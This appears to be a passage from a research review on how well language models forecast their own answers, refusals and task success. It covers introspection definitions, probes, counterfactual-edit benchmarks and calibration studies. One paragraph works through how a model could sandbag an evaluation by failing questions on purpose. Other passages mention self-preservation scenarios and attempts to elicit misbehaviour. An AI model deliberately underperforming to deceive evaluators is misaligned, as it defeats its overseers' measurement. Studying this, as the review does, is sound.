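| Task | "Self Introspection" row | Average of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a particular word | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| Predict the choice after reasoning | 68.7% | 62.5% |
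| Identify the original prompt | 39.1% | 43.4% |
| Guess the word from clues | 94.4% | 95.3% |

On this reading, models had an advantage of two points on the word task and six on the dilemmas, but no advantage on the two tasks that involve working backwards from existing text.

Unlike the outsiders in the fine-tuning experiments, those in this comparison had no examples of the target's behaviour. An outsider's failure to predict a model without such examples is weak evidence of privileged access, since even a short record of the model's past answers might be enough for the outsider to match the model's self-predictions. The word task also favours self-prediction, because a model can simply start answering the quoted prompt, whereas an outsider that did the same would produce its own first word instead of the target's.

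### Explanations as an aid to prediction

A model's explanation of its answer is not a forecast, but an observer can use it to make one. If a model explains that a patient probably has heart disease because of his age, it should be more likely to change its answer for a similar patient who is much younger. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help in this way. One model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible, which they call normalized simulatability gain:

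$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

This measure has the same form as relative skill, with the unaided prediction as the baseline. The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about people's health, jobs and finances. Explanations reduced the number of errors by 11% to 37%, depending on the model.

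To test whether it mattered who wrote the explanation, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. NSG was higher with the original explanations for all five families tested, by amounts ranging from 1.7 percentage points for Google's Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. Because predictions made without an explanation were wrong roughly a third of the time, the original explanations yielded only about one more correct prediction in every 70 to 200 than the replacements did.

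A reasoning model can consult its chain of thought when it writes the explanation, and an outsider cannot, which could explain the model's advantage. Mayne and colleagues reply that the Gemma 3 models do not reason before answering and still had an advantage, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 2.6 points.

A more serious difficulty is that the substitute explanations came from models explaining their own answers. None of those models tried to explain the model under test or saw how it answered other questions. Suppose the model under test generally treats age as the most important risk factor for heart disease, while another model gives more weight to cholesterol. Each could state its usual view in its explanation without access to how it reached this particular answer. The tested model's explanation would still predict its later answers better than the other model's explanation would. An outsider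 that had studied a few hundred of the tested model's answers might write an explanation that predicts them equally well.

Despite the average gain, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models listed. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

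### Reading the network instead of asking it

Outsiders can also predict a model's behaviour from its activations. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear classifiers as probes on activations from the 18th of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Despite the paper's title, the probe makes the prediction, and the model is never asked for one.

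The first task was to predict which answer the model would choose after a chain of thought. The probes did better than chance on all eight multiple-choice datasets, though their accuracy varied widely. Ashok and May then set a confidence threshold for each probe so that predictions above it would be right about 90% of the time on a separate set of examples. These confident predictions replaced the chain of thought; otherwise, the probe made no prediction and the model reasoned as usual. Over 27 datasets of various kinds, this reduced computation by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points.

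Probes also predicted refusals. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, they made confident predictions in 83% of cases, and more than 90% of those predictions were correct. On a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, they made confident predictions in only 15% of cases. They did worse when the model's output was longer, and better on larger models. They could hardly predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Ashok and May suggest this is because a probe can only use information that the activations already represent clearly.

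A successful probe shows that the network contains information about the coming answer, but not that the model can report it or that the information is private. The activations also represent the prompt, so a classifier that reads only the prompt might predict the answer just as well.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied this control to two earlier studies in which models appeared to report their own internal states. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations each sentence produced in a model. The model saw some examples with their group labels and then predicted the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the network's representations of the individual words, before any layer had processed them in context, and these classifiers matched or beat the model. When the groups were instead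 defined by an arbitrary direction in the activations, so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

The other study asked models to predict the relative strength of their stored knowledge (that the capital of France is Paris) and a contradicting claim in the prompt (that it is Rome). A classifier that was given only the names "France" and "Rome" did at least as well as the models. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the classifier scored 57% and 50% on two versions of the task, compared with 48% and 42% for the model.

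These studies concern internal states rather than future answers, but experiments on self-prediction need the same control. The experiment by Binder and colleagues already includes a strong version of it. GPT-4o was cross-trained only on Llama's prompts and recorded answers, and it predicted Llama's short answers much less accurately than Llama did.

Outside predictors may also become more accurate. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a separate "Behavior Forecaster" that reads a reasoning model's single attempt at a problem and predicts how consistent the model's answers would be over further attempts, and how much they would change if the input changed. Researchers label its training data by running the target model dozens to hundreds of times per input, but later forecasts don't need those runs. If a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than such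 a forecaster, that would be better evidence of privileged access than if it beat a model that had no record of its behaviour to study.

### What counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about whether to call it introspection when a model reliably predicts itself better than any outsider. Binder and colleagues say a model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. On this definition, a model that says it is bad at three-digit multiplication is introspecting only if its training included no feedback from which another model could draw the same conclusion. The definition does not specify how the model gets its information. The experiments only approximate the definition, because the outsiders saw thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour but not all of its training data.

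Comşa and Shanahan use a more permissive definition, which counts any accurate report of an internal state as introspection if the state helped to cause the report. Song and colleagues object that this would include a patient who wakes up, reads the thermometer a doctor has used on her, and correctly reports a fever. They require a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Otherwise, they argue, asking the model has no advantage over using an external evaluator.

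A defender of the permissive view can reply that information does not have to be private to be learned by introspection. A person may know by introspection that she is nervous even if everyone in the room can see it. The compute requirement also creates a problem for the evidence on short answers. A third party with access to Llama can give it the quoted prompt and read off the second letter, using about as much compute as asking for a prediction, and at temperature 0 the result will almost always be right. By that standard Llama's self-predictions are not introspection, although Song and colleagues cite the study as evidence of privileged self-access. Their definition fits better when running the model takes much more compute than asking it for a prediction, as when it forecasts the outcome of long reasoning.

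*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, sets out four criteria for counting a model's report about its own state as introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not just turn the state directly into words. These criteria separate introspection from having accurate information about oneself. A chatbot that correctly says it is a transformer-based language model may only be repeating what it learned in training. Similarly, a model that has learned that it usually refuses medical questions can predict a refusal without examining its internal state.

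The changed-behaviour test is the best reply for self-prediction, because GPT-4o's predictions followed a change in its behaviour that its earlier training could not have described. The test still measures behaviour, not a particular internal state. Lindsey's experiments insert concepts directly into a model's activations. This tests more clearly whether internal states cause the model's reports about them, but it does not test forecasts. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not directly demonstrate the representation his last criterion requires.

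Singh and colleagues argue that a test must meet two conditions. It must require privileged access, so that nobody could pass it using the input alone, and second-order computation, meaning that the model has to represent something about its own representations. They accept that Binder and colleagues meet the first condition, but argue that self-simulation would explain the result without second-order computation. In the Mount Fuji example, a model could compute "Fuji" and extract the "u" without representing "Fuji" as something it would say. This computation uses the model's internal states, but so does every other computation in the network, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

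One reply is that the condition fits only some theories of introspection. Singh and colleagues themselves mention philosophers who think that people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use for other people's, or that they find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. On those views, a model could have self-knowledge without a separate mechanism for monitoring itself. The condition also matters little to someone who only wants a forecast, since a correct prediction is equally useful whether the model reached it by simulation or by monitoring itself.

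No self-prediction score could show that a model meets the second-order condition, because a computation that meets it and one that doesn't can produce the same replies. Singh and colleagues call for experiments in which the two would lead to different results, and for evidence about the mechanism inside the network. They point out that researchers can observe all of a language model's internal computations, but not all of a human brain's.

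## Experiments that ask how a changed prompt would change the answer

People who use a language model often want to know whether a detail of the prompt affects the answer. Someone who has asked it to rank job applicants may wonder whether the order would be the same without their names, and a programmer may wonder whether a reworded instruction would produce different code. To answer such a question, the model has to predict its behaviour with each version of the prompt and compare the two predictions.

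As with other self-predictions, the user could often run the changed prompt instead of asking the model what would happen. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which trains models to answer yes-or-no questions about such changes, acknowledges this and uses the questions only to measure how much a model can learn about its own behaviour. It treats open-ended explanations as more useful because they can name a cause the reader hadn't thought of. Asking can also save work when there are many possible changes. A prompt with 20 details allows 20 single deletions and 190 deletions of two details, so testing each five times would take 1,050 runs. If the model could pick out the three most influential deletions, testing only those would take 15 runs.

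### Nine kinds of question

The benchmark by Zeng and colleagues is the broadest test of this ability. Five of its nine questions are about changed prompts. The model predicts whether an edit would change its answer, how likely that change is, which of three edits is most likely to change the answer, and which part of the prompt would affect the answer most if removed. It also writes its own edit intended to change the answer. In the other four questions, it predicts its full output, its chance of being correct (with the correct answer shown), the confidence it stated when answering earlier, and how often a feature such as a loop would appear in its output.

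The prompts come from four public datasets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), HumanEval (Python exercises), WildGuardTest (harmful and harmless requests) and BBQ (questions designed to reveal social bias). The researchers ran five rounds of tests per model, each using 25 prompts from each dataset. They wrote 17 edits to the prompts by hand. One adds "Hint: The correct answer is 42" to an arithmetic problem, another asks for the answer in metres instead of dollars, and a third adds a plea from a user whose family has been kidnapped.

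What counts as a changed answer depends on the dataset. It is a different number in arithmetic, a different option in BBQ, and a switch between refusing and complying in WildGuardTest. For code, the researchers check whether a particular feature has appeared or disappeared, because two programs can differ in many unimportant ways. A flip is a change in the most common result.

### Which information the model would trust

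In the arithmetic example, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and together they weigh 623. Zeng and colleagues added a note giving Alex's recorded weight "in this dataset" as 497 pounds. The note led GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer 622 in nearly every run, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave that answer in only 3 of 10.

All three models predicted no change for nearly the same reason. The note contradicts the problem, so they would calculate Alex's weight from the stated relationship. Opus usually did so. GPT-5.5 and Gemini also identified the contradiction when they solved the edited problem, but they usually followed the note instead of the calculation. Their error was in predicting which of the two conflicting pieces of information they would follow, not in interpreting the edit.

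The wording of the question may have contributed to the error. It included both prompts and described their only difference as "extra content", which draws attention to the note and may make it look like a trick to resist. A researcher could test this by showing the model only the edited problem and asking whether its answer would be even or odd, since 622 is even and 623 is odd.

Opus received full marks for its "No", because 623 was still its most common answer. If it always answers 623 without the note, its flip rate is 0.3. A user who relied on its prediction would be surprised in three runs out of ten, which a yes-or-no score cannot show.

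### Helper variables and other surprises

In one coding exercise, Opus had to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. Three of its five solutions to the original prompt called Python's built-in `max` function, and two used an explicit loop. The edited prompt also required three helper variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`. Variables with these names don't require a loop, but all five new solutions used one. Opus had predicted no change, reasoning that it would probably still call `max` and add the variables as dummies.

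The majority changed, so the answer key recorded a flip. The flip rate was 0.60, because 15 of the 25 possible pairs of an old and a new solution differed. Five runs of each prompt are still weak evidence that the edit had an effect. Seven of the ten solutions contained loops, and if the edit made no difference, the chance that those seven would include all five of the new solutions is

$$\binom{5}{2}\Big/\binom{10}{7} = \frac{10}{120} \approx 0.08$$

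In another, clearer failure, Opus was asked how many hours two people would need for a 360-piece jigsaw, and the prompt also told it to give a smaller number than it calculated. It ignored that instruction and gave the correct answer, 1, in all five runs. When asked which part of the prompt mattered most, it still chose the instruction. Removing the instruction did not change the answer, but removing the request for hours changed it in every run, usually to 60, the number of minutes.

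In a third case, a user who claimed to be a journalist asked about substances that bodybuilders abuse. Opus predicted that, of three edits to the prompt, a warning to assume malicious intent was the most likely to make it refuse. It complied with the user's request in all five runs that included the warning, but refused in one of the five runs that told it to reply in a rigid JSON format. The correct answer therefore depends on a single refusal, which could easily have been chance.

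In the last two cases, Opus picked the most forceful instruction as the one that would matter, and then did not follow it. A person reading the prompt might well have made the same guess. The researchers chose these examples because they were failures, so they do not show how common the pattern is.

### Skill on the whole benchmark

Of the 18 models that Zeng and colleagues compared, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill over the base-rate predictor, 0.147. That is low even compared with the roughly 0.54 that a perfect forecaster could average over the nine tasks. Larger models were not consistently better. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.108 and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B only 0.056. On the yes-or-no question of whether an answer would flip, some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several stronger frontier models.

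This does not necessarily mean that the smaller models have better self-knowledge. A strong model whose answers rarely change has little opportunity to show skill at predicting changes, and the single-run labels in this comparison are noisier for reasoning models. Letting models reason before replying raised skill in some model families and lowered it in others.

The models look better on raw scores. In a check on six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average raw score was 0.76 for predicting flips and 0.92 for choosing the most influential of three edits. The second figure may be high largely because ties were scored leniently. Rewording the questions changed the average over five tasks by at most 0.02, so one poorly chosen wording probably does not explain the low skill.

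### Training by reinforcement

Zeng and colleagues then tried to improve these predictions by training. They took prompts from about 100 public datasets, leaving out the four used for testing, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write edits meant to either change another model's answer or leave it the same. They ran that model on both versions and sent failed edits back for revision. The revisions were necessary because Opus predicted the effects of its edits poorly. Its first edits changed Qwen3-8B's answers too rarely on knowledge tests and too often on open-ended tasks.

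The researchers used these records to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 replies to each question, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. A reply earned 0.5 for being in the right format and up to 1 more for accuracy. The table gives each model's skill on the held-out benchmark before and after training on all the question types together:

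| Question | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this edit change your answer? | −0.11 → 0.00 | −0.07 → −0.09 | 0.08 → −0.03 |
| How likely is it to? | −0.11 → −0.02 | −0.07 → −0.07 | −0.05 → −0.04 |
| Which of three edits is most likely to? | −0.06 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| Which part of the prompt matters most? | −0.03 → −0.02 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.10 |
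| Write an edit that changes your answer | 0.49 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Predict your full output | 0.17 → 0.24 | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| How likely are you to be correct? | −0.05 → 0.03 | −0.03 → 0.00 | 0.01 → −0.04 |
| What confidence did you state? | −0.26 → −0.10 | −0.08 → −0.06 | −0.22 → −0.03 |
| How often will this feature appear? | −0.12 → −0.01 | 0.05 → 0.06 | −0.10 → −0.04 |
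| **Average of all nine** | −0.01 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.08 → 0.13 |
| **Average without the two free-text tasks** | −0.10 → 0.00 | −0.01 → 0.00 | −0.03 → 0.00 |

Average skill rose for all three models. Qwen's gain of 0.012 is about the size of the uncertainty in its original score, but Qwen3 models of three sizes also improved in a separate comparison with 20 rounds of testing.

The last row of the table, calculated from the published task scores, shows that essentially all of the positive average after training comes from the two free-text tasks, writing an edit and predicting the full output. On those tasks, the model's whole score counts as skill. On the other seven, training only brought the models up to the level of a constant guess. The clearest exception is choosing among three edits, where all three models had positive skill after training.

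Better formatting also explains part of the improvement. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B often used up its token limit while reasoning and never replied, which earned the worst possible score. When Zeng and colleagues divided the gain in raw score between more readable replies and more accurate ones, accuracy accounted for 88% in Qwen, 45% in Llama and 38% in GPT-OSS.

Only Llama improved on the most direct question, predicting whether an edit will cause a flip. One possible reason is that the researchers balanced the training data (42.5% of the edits in Llama's set caused flips). If flips are rarer among the test edits, a model trained on balanced data will predict too many of them.

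### Learning one question and facing another

The researchers also trained copies of each model on a single question type, and the results varied widely. Training Llama to choose among three edits raised its skill at that question from −0.06 to 0.07. Training it instead to identify the most important part of the prompt raised the same skill more, to 0.15, but barely improved its skill at identifying that part, which went from −0.03 to about zero. Training Qwen to recall its stated confidence lowered its skill at predicting features from 0.05 to −0.15.

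Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given replies, transferred much worse than reinforcement learning. The comparison used only training data on the probability that an edit causes a flip, and average skill over all nine tasks was:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | −0.11 | 0.10 |
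| Reinforcement only | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought Llama to an AUROC of about 0.73 on held-out cases of the question it was trained on, compared with 0.70 for reinforcement learning. On other questions, the fine-tuned model often produced gibberish, which scored zero. The drop therefore reflects a lost ability to reply in other formats and gives little information about whether self-knowledge transfers to other questions. Binder and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, but tested only the kinds of question they had trained on.

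The comparison also gives some evidence that rehearsal helps slightly. In the best supervised format, Llama wrote out its answers to the original and edited prompts before giving a probability, and reached an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out cases. It reached 0.71 when it gave the probability alone. Training it to imitate Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations of why the answer did or did not change made its forecasts worse, with an AUROC of 0.67.

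### Changes in the middle of a conversation

A second set of training data came from conversations of up to ten turns, some with simulated tools. The conversations covered 20 behaviours, including flattery, self-preservation and deference to users. One model picked a point in a finished conversation and changed something there, such as the system prompt, a user's message or the result of a tool call. In one case, the user said they helped to hire staff at an AI laboratory, which might make the model more favourable about that laboratory's research. The model under test then continued from the altered point, and a judge model scored the behaviour from 1 to 10.

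The model had to predict the new score without seeing the full conversation. This is closer to predicting an agent's behaviour than the single-prompt questions are, because the change affects the score through several later turns. For some behaviours, however, nearly all scores were 1 or 2, so a model could do well by always predicting a low score.

Training only on these conversations raised average skill on the nine single-prompt tasks for Llama and GPT-OSS but lowered it for Qwen. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as weak and unreliable transfer. Llama and GPT-OSS are the two models whose earlier gains came mostly from better formatting, and the conversation training also rewarded readable replies. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from the models learning to finish their answers. Separating format from accuracy, as the researchers did for the earlier training, would show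 how much.

The researchers also tested whether self-reports help an auditor. In 100 scenarios, the model described what might lead it to misbehave, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the description before trying to make the model misbehave. With the reports, Sonnet elicited slightly more misbehaviour from Llama and Qwen, but the differences were mostly within the margin of error, and the researchers claim no clear benefit.

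### Models that write the edit themselves

The benchmark's edit-writing task comes from earlier work on self-generated counterfactual explanations, in which a model explains its answer by changing the input so that it would answer differently. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) gives several reasons for interest in such explanations, including that people often explain things by contrast, and that an explanation of what would have led to a different decision suits laws that give people a right to an explanation.

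Mayne, Kearns and colleagues studied the same task in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). A model $f$ assigns an input $x$ to one of two classes, then writes a new input $x'$ that should receive the other class, $y'$. The researchers check it by giving $x'$ to the model in a new conversation. An edit is valid if it works. The most informative edit is also the smallest, where $d$ measures the size of the change:

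$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} d(x,x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x') = y'$$

Suppose a model has classified a film review as negative. Rewriting the whole review as enthusiastic praise will almost certainly change the model's answer, but it would change any competent reader's answer too, so we learn nothing specific to this model. To find the smallest edit that changes its answer, the model has to predict how it would classify reviews that are nearly balanced between praise and criticism.

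Mayne and colleagues found a trade-off between changing the model's answer and keeping the edit small. When models could edit freely, their edits usually changed the answer but were much larger than necessary. When asked for minimal edits, the models tended to change too little to alter the answer. Prompting them to predict their own response to the edit did not help significantly. Both kinds of error suggest that the models can roughly identify what kind of edit is needed but not how large it must be.

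This trade-off affects how to interpret the high edit-writing scores in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark. The three open models' edits changed the answer about half the time before training and about 60% to 66% of the time after it. The prompt asks for a small edit, but a large one scores the same. In one training example, GPT-OSS-20B had to edit a question so that its own answer would change. The question was how many artworks a society showed at its first annual exhibition, and the model replaced "first" with "second". This small edit worked by turning the question into a different one, which requires no knowledge of how GPT-OSS in particular behaves.

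*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often wrote edits that changed their own decisions, and that their edits focused more on the evidence people had marked as important. Guiding models with rationales in the prompt made the edits smaller and more like human choices, but less likely to change the model's decision. An edit that looks sensible to people can therefore be a worse guide to what the model would do.

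Haochen Shi and colleagues (2025) studied a related question in *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*. According to Zeng and colleagues, a model in this study claims that it would or would not still answer correctly if the prompt changed in a specified way. When a question has one right answer and the model already gives it, this is the same as claiming that its answer would or would not stay the same. The two claims can differ when the model starts out wrong, because the changed prompt may lead it to another wrong answer. A claim about correctness also requires the model to judge which answer is right, as well as predict its own behaviour, so a false claim may come from not knowing the right answer.

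## Forecasts of success and failure on whole tasks

A forecast of success combines a prediction about the model with a judgement about the task. To predict whether it will fix a bug, a coding agent has to estimate how hard the bug is and its own skill at fixing bugs of that kind. Early research used factual questions that can be answered in a sentence, while later studies use programming and research tasks that take dozens of steps.

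### Knowing whether one knows the answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would answer it correctly. The paper calls this P(IK), for "I know". For each training question, they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know", so the ideal estimate for that question was two-thirds.

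The researchers added an extra output to the network to produce the estimate. They also tried having the model write a percentage as text, but saw no major gains in early experiments. P(IK) falls between a self-prediction and a probe, because they trained the whole network to produce the number, but the number never appears in the model's text.

The table shows the largest model's scores after training on trivia alone, then after training on the first four kinds of question together:

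| Questions | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 → 0.87 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 → 0.99 | 0.19 → 0.04 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 → 0.85 | 0.43 → 0.11 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 → 0.88 | 0.16 → 0.11 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.12 |

The arithmetic results show the difference between discrimination and calibration. After training on trivia alone, the model could distinguish the sums it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities did not match how often it was right, so its Brier score was poor. It mostly underestimated itself on unfamiliar material. Later studies, which ask chatbots to write their confidence as a percentage, nearly always find that they overestimate themselves.

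P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

A model could do well on this test by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different mixtures of text, and looked at trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 46% to the questions only it got right and 41% to those only model B got right. Model B gave 48% to the questions only it got right and 41% to those only model A got right. Each model therefore had a little information about its own knowledge.

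They also trained each model to predict the other. The calculation used earlier for Llama and GPT-4o gives the bonus for predicting oneself, here in units of AUROC:

$$2\delta = 0.863 + 0.872 - 0.846 - 0.863 = 0.026$$

The bonus is about 0.013, on forecasts with an AUROC of about 0.86. The other model could also learn nearly everything that made the forecasts accurate. The two models shared part of their training data, so a less similar model might have done worse.

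### Forecasts before the work starts

Kaddour and colleagues extend P(IK) to "P(IS)", the probability that "I succeed". Success depends on the agent's tools and on tests it may not be able to see, as well as on what the model knows. Attempts are also expensive, so researchers often run only one per task, which gives a noisier measure of success than the 30 answers per question used for P(IK).

Barkan and colleagues began with short tasks, the 1,140 Python problems in the BigCodeBench benchmark. They told each model not to solve the problem, warned it that wrongly predicting success could lead to "a very costly mistake", and asked it to give only its percentage chance of success. They turned hidden reasoning off because a reasoning model could have solved the whole problem before giving its forecast. The model then attempted the problem in a separate conversation.

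All the models, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, overestimated their success rate. Most predicted which problems they would solve better than chance (AUROC above 0.5). Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC appeared to improve too, although most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

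There is little evidence on how well people would do at these coding tasks. Barkan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Trent Cash and others in which language models' confidence on trivia and hand-drawn pictures was usually about as accurate as people's, or more accurate.

Overconfidence can limit a model's ability to deceive an evaluator. To hide its ability by scoring exactly 50% on a test, a model would need an accurate estimate of how many questions it could answer. If it estimates 90% but can solve only 60%, it would try about 56% of the questions, fail the rest on purpose, and score about 33%. Barkan and colleagues expect such a shortfall to be large and probably detectable for the models they tested.

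Kaddour and colleagues used longer tasks, 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to change real software projects. The average solution changes 107 lines across about four files. Before the work began, a forecasting agent could read the code but not run or edit it. Other forecasting agents made estimates when the working agent was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through its steps, and again when it had finished. The table gives the average estimates and the AUROCs, with 95% intervals where the researchers published them:

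| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Average estimate** | | | |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| At 25%, 50%, 75% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 58%, 37%, 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
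| At 25%, 50%, 75% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |
| After the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

When forecasting before they started a task, all three models did worse than a base-rate predictor that always states the model's actual success rate. The Brier scores were 0.33 for GPT against 0.23 for the base rate, 0.77 against 0.17 for Gemini, and 0.34 against 0.20 for Claude. Gemini gave almost every task a near-certain chance of success, which left no room to separate successes from failures. The AUROC intervals for GPT and Claude both include 0.5, the chance level.

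### Newer agents and smaller models

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) also found overconfidence in more recent models. In *Blind Spots*, they tested agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. They compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks. Each model made its forecast from the task description alone. It then attempted each task 32 times, which gave a far more precise measure of its true success rate than a single attempt would.

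Adding the published overconfidence to the success rates gives the approximate average forecasts:

| | TBLite: forecast | TBLite: solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, the three models' success rates differ by 31 points but their forecasts differ by only 9. GLM is better calibrated largely because its success rate is closer to what all three models forecast. Similarly, the small model Tmax is 16 points less overconfident than the small model it was built from, mostly because it solves more tasks. Its forecasts are only about 3 points lower.

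One task required an agent to add token authentication to a web service. Qwen and GLM each forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its forecast, but Qwen failed every time. On another task, the model with the higher forecast did succeed more often. Qwen predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

On TBLite, GLM's Brier score was 0.21, Tmax's was 0.30 and Qwen's was 0.40. A constant forecast of 73% would have scored no worse than 0.20 for GLM, so even the best of these forecasters did not beat the base-rate predictor. GLM was the only frontier model in the study, so these results don't show whether the strongest closed models do better.

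### Forecasts while the agent works

An agent should be able to improve its forecast as it works, since it sees the code and learns whether its first ideas succeed. Barkan and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests, excluding one that was unusable for technical reasons. They gave ten model configurations from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. They told the agent that they were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, not its success at the task.

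All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose over the first steps and then fell below its starting value. This happened because they quickly became confident on the tasks they would complete and more slowly became confident on those they would fail. For example, suppose a model's estimates rise to 90% within ten steps on the tasks it will complete, but rise slowly from 60% to 88% over the whole run on those it will fail. The estimates separate the two groups well at step ten and hardly at all by the end. The decline cannot be due to finished tasks dropping out of the calculation, because the researchers kept each one's last estimate.

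As they worked, most of the OpenAI models got better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Several Sonnet models' AUROC recovered when the researchers asked them to reflect on their submitted work.

Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in confidence, which they call "cold feet". Their forecasting agents' estimated chance of success fell during the run for 71% of tasks with GPT and 97% with Claude. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate had dropped to 17%, ten points below its actual success rate. But the estimates fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed. Claude's fell slightly more on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points).

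GPT's calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19 over the same period, but its AUROC stayed near 0.5. Its estimates moved closer to the base rate without becoming better at identifying failures. A rule that stopped an attempt when the estimate dropped below 50% would therefore have stopped good and bad attempts at nearly the same rate.

The two studies used different models and tasks, but who made the estimate may also matter. In the first study, the agent judged a plan it was carrying out. In the second, a separate agent read the unfinished work and was told to consider whether there were signs of confusion, though unfinished work can look confused even when it is going well.

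### Why confidence halfway says little about the outcome

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested agents that search the web for answers to difficult questions. Five open-weight models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step, on three sets of questions. The mean AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, then jumped to 0.85 when the agent gave its final answer. Neither signals computed from the models' token probabilities nor classifiers that combined these signals with the stated confidence did better at any stage.

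The researchers attribute this to path switching, where an agent abandons one line of search and tries another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, reporting 70% and then 65% confidence. It next tried the Nobel Prize clue, and finally combined the clues. Its early confidence referred to searches it later gave up. On BrowseComp, the set with the longest searches, 87% of attempts contained at least one detectable switch, and the average was 8.5 switches.

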